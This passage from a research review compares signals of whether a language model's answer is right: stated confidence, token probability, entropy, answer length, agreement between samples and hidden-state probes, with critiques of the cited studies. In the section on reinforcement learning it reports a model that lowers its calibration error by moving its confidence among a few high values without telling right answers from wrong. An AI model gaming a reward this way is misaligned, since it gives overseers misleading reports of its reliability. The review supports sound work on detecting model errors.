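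Kumaran then calculated how well each signal predicts the decision in the third step and subtracted how well it predicts correctness:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Stated confidence on the labelled scale predicted what the model would do with an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median gap of +0.13. The median gap for token probability was +0.02.

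A gap like this could arise simply because the model's confidence is an imperfect estimate of correctness, which the model compares with a threshold when deciding whether to abstain. In the five-answer example from the first section, the right answers had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the wrong ones had 0.8 and 0.3. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, confidence predicts that decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is still 0.67, so the gap is 0.33.

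To address this, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from stated confidence. This leaves the residual, the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't account for. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and predict neither outcome. The table gives the median AUROCs, including those for the reverse calculation, which subtracts from token probability the part that stated confidence predicts.

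| Residual | Predicts the decision | Predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The residual of stated confidence, meaning the part that token probability doesn't explain, predicted the decision in all eight combinations but was useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. In several combinations, a lower residual went with more correct answers, so the residual can't be evidence of correctness that token probability missed.

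However, the residual might predict the decision even under the dull explanation, in which the model abstains when its confidence, noise included, falls below the threshold, because the noise then affects both the rating and the decision. Suppose a model overrates every answer that contains a famous name. It will rate such answers highly and later commit to them, whether or not they are right, so the residual will predict the decision but not correctness. The analysis can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a misjudgement of correctness that the model makes twice. The difference hardly matters for oversight, because whatever stated confidence adds to token probability doesn't help to find wrong answers in these models.

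Stated confidence and token probability compare differently in reasoning models. Kumaran tested four of these models on four benchmarks, and the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the answer's probability is close to 1 and barely reflects earlier doubts.

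Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66.

Kumaran used steering to test whether the internal state behind stated confidence can influence the decision to abstain. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state while the model runs. Here the list was the average hidden state for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran made a second list the same way from token probability, then removed from the first list whatever the two had in common. Steering towards low confidence with what remained made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model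 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The part of the second list specific to token probability also shifted the decision.

The internal state linked to stated confidence can therefore affect what the model does with an answer, independently of any overlap with token probability. This evidence comes from one model, because the two lists were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

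### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why a model's stated confidence can be poor when its hidden state contains better information. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state before the answer, the share of runs in which the model was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem.

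A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Kumaran's probes for correctness and for the decision were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for good confidence statements but don't use it when they write the number.

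Perpendicular directions don't by themselves prove that two signals are unrelated. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers that are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they always give the same output. Miao and Ungar partly addressed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as the 79° between random sets. This makes a shared direction less likely, but measuring the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the same answers would give more direct evidence.

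The relation also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions by subtracting average hidden states, as Kumaran did for steering, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. They suspect that effort on a hard problem wrongly raises the model's stated confidence. If so, it would be better to ask for the confidence rating in a separate request.

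They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated numbers. For each question, they steered the model just enough to make it state a confidence close to the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The method requires access to the hidden state and correctness labels to train the probe, so it loses the main advantage of stated confidence. Someone who has both could show users the probe's prediction instead. The corrected number also applies to the question as a whole, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same confidence.

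### Attempts to repair stated confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but the calibration error of their token probabilities rose by 13.1 points. Instruction tuning also worsened the calibration of the models' stated confidence.

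They also showed the tuned models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models stated percentages 18 points higher on average for their "own" answers, and with verbal labels the difference was 27 points. A simple fix is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for the confidence, which lowered the calibration error for percentages by 18 points on average. But the researchers asked about all four options of every question, and three of the four are always wrong. Almost any change that lowers confidence would improve calibration on such a set, so the gain may be smaller for answers the model chose. A uniform drop would also leave the answers ranked in the same order of confidence.

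Training a model to state better confidence can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an attempt to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli asked the model 2,000 other questions ten times each and turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to train the model to state these targets, using only questions where its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers.

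AUROC fell to 0.509, about chance, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli had left out the questions the model usually got wrong, which removed nearly all the low confidence targets. The model could therefore do well in training by stating 95% every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, an unplanned change. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. It was 0.501 when Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions before training, so the gain came from the targets rather than from training itself. The new model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so a reviewer who checked only the 5% answers would have found about 77% of the errors. But the model also made more errors, with an accuracy of only 49.7%. The result is exploratory, and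 Cacioli calls for a replication.

The title refers to self-consistency, but the targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for this count, which mostly reflects that the model got the same questions right or wrong nearly every time. Without the key, one could only measure how often the runs agree.

A lack of low values also limits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. One common reward for a response with stated confidence c is

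R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets −0.81, and the same answer with 0.2 gets −0.04, so the reward favours low confidence in wrong answers. But a model can learn this only if it sometimes states low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated less than 0.5 in under 5% of their responses. They also proved that the push training gives to any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it.

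Training Qwen3-8B with this reward lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model had moved its confidence between a few high values, which is enough to match its average accuracy but not to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues address this by teaching the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the response's own correctness, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 for right responses and (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 for wrong ones. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target value. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the stated confidence, so it doesn't learn to imitate the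 reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this step improved calibration and AUROC for all five training methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

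## Token entropy, answer length and agreement between samples

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from how it writes its answer, without asking it. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Researchers can also count the tokens in the answer, or run the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Low entropy, a short answer and agreement between samples all seem like natural reasons to trust a model.

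### Uncertainty about words and about answers

The token entropy at each step is −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ, where pᵥ is the probability of token v. Researchers average it over the whole output or over the tokens of the final answer.

Much of this uncertainty can be about wording. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it starts its reply with "Canberra" with a probability of 0.5, "The" with 0.25 and "It" with 0.25. The entropy at this token is 1.04 nats, but if every continuation names Canberra, the answer itself is certain. Entropy can also be low when the answer is uncertain. A model might reason its way to 12 in half of its runs and to 15 in the other half, and then write the number it has reached with a probability of 0.99. The entropy at that number is only about 0.06 nats.

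Comparing the answers from several runs avoids both problems. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to compute semantic entropy by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups' shares. This gives 0 for Canberra and ln 2, or 0.69, for the choice between 12 and 15. Semantic entropy measures agreement, as self-consistency does, but it also depends on how the less common answers are distributed.

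In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the signals in eight open models from the Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 families. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 outputs. The problems came from three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AMC and AIME) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond with four options and MMLU-Pro with ten).

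The entropy of the answer's tokens did not reliably predict correctness. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC was 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy. The MATH-500 figure is based on few errors, since the model got 96% of the answers right. But even averaged over the five sets, the AUROC of token entropy did not exceed 0.621 for any model. The entropy of the eight sampled answers was a better predictor, with an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879, depending on the model.

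This is probably because a reasoning model settles on its answer before writing it, as in the example with 12 and 15. Kumaran's commit-or-abstain experiment also suggested this explanation. Althoubi also reports that when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, its more probable answers were more likely to be wrong. This claim is based on a regression on six signals, in which the answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. But the weight measures only what the probability adds to the other five signals, which include agreement, so it could be negative even if more probable answers were right more often overall.

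### A condition for entropy to track correctness

In the earlier example of Paris and Lyon, a model's entropy fell to zero although its answer was wrong. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues propose a condition under which falling entropy would be linked to correctness, the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. They consider the model's probabilities for the possible final answers after each step of its reasoning. Write δₖ for the amount by which step k lowers the entropy of these probabilities, and Δₖ for the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the probability of a valid answer. The condition is

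E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] > 0

which means that when a step makes the model more certain, the valid answer becomes more probable on average.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.2. A good step changes these to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a bad step to 0.1, 0.9 and 0. Both lower the entropy from 1.05 to 0.33, but Δ is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 for the good step and ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 for the bad one. If three quarters of such steps are good, the average Δ is 0.26 and the condition holds, even though the other quarter make the model more certain of a wrong answer. If only half are good, the average is −0.29 and the condition fails.

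Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues proved that if a model learns to predict text closely enough, it also learns how reasoning relates to the answers that follow it. Those answers may still be wrong. The researchers therefore expected the condition to fail in models trained only on raw text, and to hold better after training on correct solutions or with rewards for right answers.

Because testing the condition at every step would have taken too much computation, the researchers estimated the answer probabilities at several points in each solution by sampling continuations. They then correlated the entropy with −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer. A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain.

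They tested 16 models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the correlation was negative for five of the seven models trained only on raw text and positive for all nine with further training. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction tuning raised the correlation from −0.315 to 0.755. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also reports that the way a model's uncertainty changes during a solution strongly predicts correctness in mathematics and logic. Uncertainty fell in both right and wrong solutions, and the difference between them was mainly in certain parts of the solution.

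On MATH, which is harder, the correlation was negative for nine of the 16 models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues think this is because the problems were too hard for many of the models. That explanation is doubtful for the most negative correlation, −0.775, which came from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that this model solved up to 91% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the length of its reasoning. Unfinished outputs may have contributed to the negative correlation. Gonzàlez I Català's team limited the length of outputs and counted all unreadable answers as one answer, so if more continuations were cut off, entropy could fall while the right answer became less probable.

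### Low entropy in invented citations

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as questions about people who don't exist. Token entropy separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757. Separating right answers from wrong ones is a slightly different task, because a model can get an answerable question wrong or rightly decline an unanswerable one.

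Entropy was still useful for deciding which outputs to check. The models were right 75.8% of the time without checks. Checking 20% of outputs, chosen by entropy, raised this to 86.7%. Choosing them by length instead raised it to 82.8%, and checking a random 20% would have given about 80.6%.

For citations, however, Mason and Anand report that entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones. A model can easily produce a surname and a year in the usual format without any publication behind them, whereas a real reference requires specific details about which the model is less certain. A reviewer who checked the highest-entropy citations first would tend to start with the real ones. Mason and Anand give no AUROC for citations, and their list of question types includes invented citations but no real ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. They recommend looking citations up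 in a database instead of relying on entropy.

### Length as a sign of difficulty

Long answers are often wrong. *U-Space* (2026) compared the reasoning of three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the lengths overlapped substantially. In Althoubi's comparison, length distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.965 on AMC, which has only 83 problems.

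Much of this comes from problem difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. Solution length had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on one set of problems and 0.57 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for token entropy. The correlation for length was about as strong among problems the model had solved, so a long solution can mean that the model has solved a hard problem.

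Wrong answers can be longer than right answers to the same problem, so difficulty does not fully explain the link between length and error. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers per problem from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On average, the wrong answers were about 5,500 tokens longer in one model and 5,900 in the other.

Some of the longest outputs are wrong because they never reach an answer. Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens per output. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 28% of its AIME samples wrong, and more than a quarter of those wrong samples contained no readable answer, probably because most had hit the limit. Length can identify these failures, but so can checking whether the output ends with an answer.

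Other signals can predict correctness only because they track answer length. Althoubi counted words that seem to express doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. But longer solutions contained more of these words, and the AUROC dropped to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain.

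Length also had the largest drop in AUROC of any signal when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four datasets. The drop ranged from 0.079 to 0.220 across the eight models. On the multiple-choice tests, length's AUROC was between 0.521 and 0.798. Althoubi attributes the drop to length varying less on those tests, whereas in open mathematics it follows difficulty over a wide range.

Whether a long answer is a sign of error also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* sorted solutions to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right up to 93.3% of the time in the shorter groups but only 44.4% of the time in the longest. For QwQ-32B, accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and the longest group was not the worst. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested a different task, finding causal relations in text, and Claude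 Opus 4.5 did slightly better when it reasoned longer. Its average F1 score was 0.50 for the quarter of answers with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 for the quarter with the longest, so a rule that rejects long answers would have made its results worse.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Agreement is useful only if wrong answers vary. If a model gives ten different wrong answers in ten runs, anyone can see that something is amiss, but ten identical wrong answers look like certainty. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

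C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of them equal to a. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

Reasoning models are hard to compare with other models because they usually differ in size and training. The two Qwen3 models don't have this problem because a setting switches their reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The table shows the average collision index.

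| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. Four of the differences have intervals that include zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten go in the same direction. Wrong answers were also more alike in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems where the model made errors both with and without reasoning. This restriction matters because a model that reasons makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones might come from unusual problems.

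The experiment doesn't show why this happens, but special training can't explain the difference, since the weights are the same. One possibility, which Althoubi did not test, is that reasoning removes random slips, such as a wrong carry in a sum, which give a different result each time. The remaining errors would then more often come from a misunderstanding that recurs in every run.

Turning reasoning on made agreement a slightly weaker signal. In Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other sets. The fall was similar in Qwen3-32B, but agreement did not get worse on every set. The paper's title overstates the problem, since agreement still detected many errors. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model got wrong in most runs, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

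Other signals added little to agreement. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting a vote over the eight runs by confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote. A regression on six signals, fitted on MATH-500, did no better than agreement alone on the other four benchmarks.

On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses limit how well any signal can predict correctness. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. The best possible signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is therefore K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, so with c = 0.25, K is 0.18 and the limit is 0.735. Its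 AUROC for agreement between samples was 0.605, which is poor, but less poor compared with 0.735 than with 1.

### Errors that every run repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, where 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. They call these errors self-consistent. When semantic entropy was used to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from its errors on science questions from SciQ, the AUROC was 0.461 for self-consistent errors and 0.882 for other errors.

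An AUROC near or below chance is almost inevitable here because the researchers selected these errors for agreement between samples. The errors therefore have an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, and right answers can only tie with them or have higher entropy. If 90% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.9/2 = 0.45.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Agreement between samples would therefore miss a larger share of the errors as models get larger. Token probability was not a good substitute, since its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.819 on the errors that varied to 0.633 on the self-consistent ones.

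Common misconceptions are one source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which tests for these misconceptions. The paper attributes the low score to models having learned the misconceptions and stating them confidently.

A model's samples can agree often even when their agreement says little about whether the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a university course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases, compared with 52% overall, so accepting only answers with high agreement would hardly have helped. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of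 the time when agreement was high. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and no step-by-step prompts. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than GPT-4.1-mini's, although the two models were equally accurate.

A majority vote over a model's answers can lower the chance of a right answer on individual questions. Suppose a model gives the right option in 30% of its runs and one wrong option in 50%. A single run has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over many runs will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect in two small models on GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% in the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% in the second. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7%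 for the second. This is unsurprising for models that are usually wrong, because voting favors the answer a model gives most often.

Unanimous errors also occur in diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, ran four such models 20 times on each of 400 questions. In 78 of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, the output settled early within each run, at least 90% of the runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong. These cases made up 13.4% of all wrong results, and all but one were unanimous.

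Agreement alone would miss far more wrong results than the 13.4%, because that figure counts only outputs that also settled early. The percentage implies that about 582 of the 1,600 combinations were wrong. Fewer than 90% of the runs agreed in only 169 combinations. Even if all 169 were wrong, at least 413 of the wrong results, or 71%, had 90% agreement or more. These models gave the same answer in all 20 runs for 84% of the combinations. By the same reasoning, at least 24% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 36% of all answers. Agreement was associated with correctness, but it varied too little across combinations to provide much information about which answers were correct.

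Agreement can therefore detect errors that change from run to run, but not errors that repeat. More runs don't help detect repeated errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 1,000 runs will only estimate that 95% more precisely.

Rewording a question sometimes exposes an error that a model makes consistently. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option for an easy algebra problem but the right one for all seven rewordings of it. Their consistency measure compares the answers to the rewordings only with each other, so it gave this problem a perfect score. Comparing them with the original answer would have revealed the mistake.

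Another option is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But in an exploratory check on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence than agreement between runs of one model, but it can't rule out a shared error.

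## Probes trained on hidden states

Unlike agreement between samples, a probe might expose mistakes that a model makes every time, because researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Probes did best in most tests on image questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.971 for two models. But a probe will use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with right answers in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with correctness.

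### Training, data splits and layers

Most probes are logistic regressions on the numbers hᵢ in the hidden state. With a weight wᵢ for each number and a constant b, the estimated probability that the answer is right is:

p = σ(Σ wᵢhᵢ + b)

Training adjusts the weights so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes on seven models, using 500 trivia questions. In the two largest models, the hidden state has about 4,000 numbers. A probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it must be judged on questions it wasn't trained on. Roy and colleagues therefore compressed each hidden state to between 97 and 184 numbers that preserve 95% of the variation. They divided the questions into five parts and tested each part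 with a probe trained on the other four.

When a model answers the same question several times, all its answers must go into the same part of the data, either training or test. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising questions that the model usually gets wrong. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes on programs written by two language models and kept all the programs for each problem together.

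Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best. If they choose the layer by its score on the test data, part of that score is luck. Aiersilan picked the best layer by AUROC and reports at least 0.997 on one benchmark and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. Luck can't explain 0.997, but superficial differences between the right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark might. Campos and colleagues chose the layer more carefully, using four fifths of the test problems, then measured AUROC on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

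### What a probe can learn instead of correctness

A probe that only detects "2025" in the question will appear to predict correctness if the test combines easy questions about older events, which the model gets right, with questions about events after its training data ends, which it gets wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure questions about older events that the model gets wrong, then testing the probe only on questions about older events. It also requires a probe to beat a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as year, subject, length and keywords, a comparison that most studies of probes leave out.

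*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on hidden states could predict if the model's answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.683 before the model had stated its answer, and a classifier using token probabilities and features of the question reached 0.681. Combining the two added only about 0.05. The study then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty could not help either method. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the classifier.

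Despite this result, a second set of 237 pairs suggests that the probe does not detect correctness. In 185 of them, the model stated its final answer later in the right response than in the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of those 185 pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting how soon the model would commit to an answer.

A probe trained to detect correctness can also pick up whether the model judges its answer to be correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked them in a separate prompt whether they believed each answer. For each subject, Lu subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers to get a direction for correctness, then tested that direction on the other subject. The test used only answers that the model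 had firmly misjudged, meaning right answers it rejected and wrong answers it endorsed. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43.

The choice of answers makes such low figures likely. If the model's judgement and the direction depend on the same imperfect evidence, the direction will fail wherever the judgement does. It could still work well on ordinary answers, where the judgement is usually right, but it would miss the errors that the model judges to be correct, which a reviewer can't find by asking the model. Transfer to a new subject is weak evidence that a probe has found something like truth, although researchers often take it as a sign of this. In Lu's tests, a direction fitted to the model's self-judgement transferred in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928.

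### Probes against output confidence

Roy and colleagues compared their probes with output confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The table shows both AUROCs.

| Model | Parameters | Answers right | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
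| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence predicted correctness better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Roy and colleagues give the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the two figures in their table differ by only 0.101. The larger gap is consistent with using a probe trained at the last of the five text positions they tried, where its AUROC was 0.604. Confidence did better even in the table, which favours the probes by using the best position and layer for each. But 500 questions is little training data, and with so few, the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 in the mid-sized models could be due to chance.

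Probes can clearly outperform output confidence when it is a poor signal. Campos and colleagues asked models whether their own programs were correct, then tested which signals predicted whether the one-word verdict was right. For gpt-oss-20b on competition problems, the probability of the verdict had an AUROC of 0.569, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.829.

Unlike output confidence, a probe can also work before the model has written anything. In the five larger models, Roy and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 at this point. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the signal was stronger there than four tokens into the answer (p = 0.012 and p = 0.038). Neither difference survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, although Roy and colleagues write that the first does.

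Roy and colleagues did not test whether the early signal contains anything beyond the features of the question, which matters more for screening questions in advance. There is reason to doubt that it does, because in Pythia-410M the best layer was the embedding layer, where the hidden state depends only on the last token of the prompt. That token can hardly show whether the model knows the answer, and the researchers say the result may be an artefact of how they extracted the data.

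Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give better evidence for an early signal. They trained probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only the hidden state after the model had read the question. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. But, like Miao and Ungar's corrected confidence, the probes give every answer to a question the same score.

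### Steering along the probe's direction

If a probe finds a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, steering along it might turn a wrong answer into a right one. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths in each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became right.

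This agrees with the experiments on single neurons, in which neurons that predicted errors did not control them. It is also expected when the model lacks the fact, because the added numbers are the same for every question and so can't supply the name of a particular river or singer.

However, exactly zero corrections among the seven models' total of about 2,400 wrong answers is suspicious. Roy and colleagues also report no corrections when the models picked their tokens partly at random, although rerunning a question this way normally corrects some wrong answers without any steering. The intervention or the scoring may not have worked as intended. Even if both worked, the result would not rule out other kinds of steering, because they steered at a single position.

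### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Correction should be easier if the hidden state contains the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer in the hidden state using a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt assigns, for example, "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and the model has to give the first key's value. The possible answers are a list of about 50 short words. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20% of the time, and in 64% of its errors it gave a wrong word from the list.

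On those errors, a probe trained on the last layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A probe trained on a middle layer recovered it 8.3% of the time. The last-layer probe's rate fell to 39.0% with twice as much filler. In a harder version of the task, which assigns several values to the same key and asks for the first, its rate was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

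A linear probe could thus often recover the information even though the model gave a different answer. But the probe doesn't show which answers are wrong. Karim and colleagues trained it only on errors, so it could have learned to pick a candidate word that the model didn't output. That rule would fail whenever the model was right.

Changing the prompt could also correct the model's answers. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. It got 399 right when the prompt repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. This helps locate the problem but is not a general remedy, because whoever writes the reminders has to know which assignment matters.

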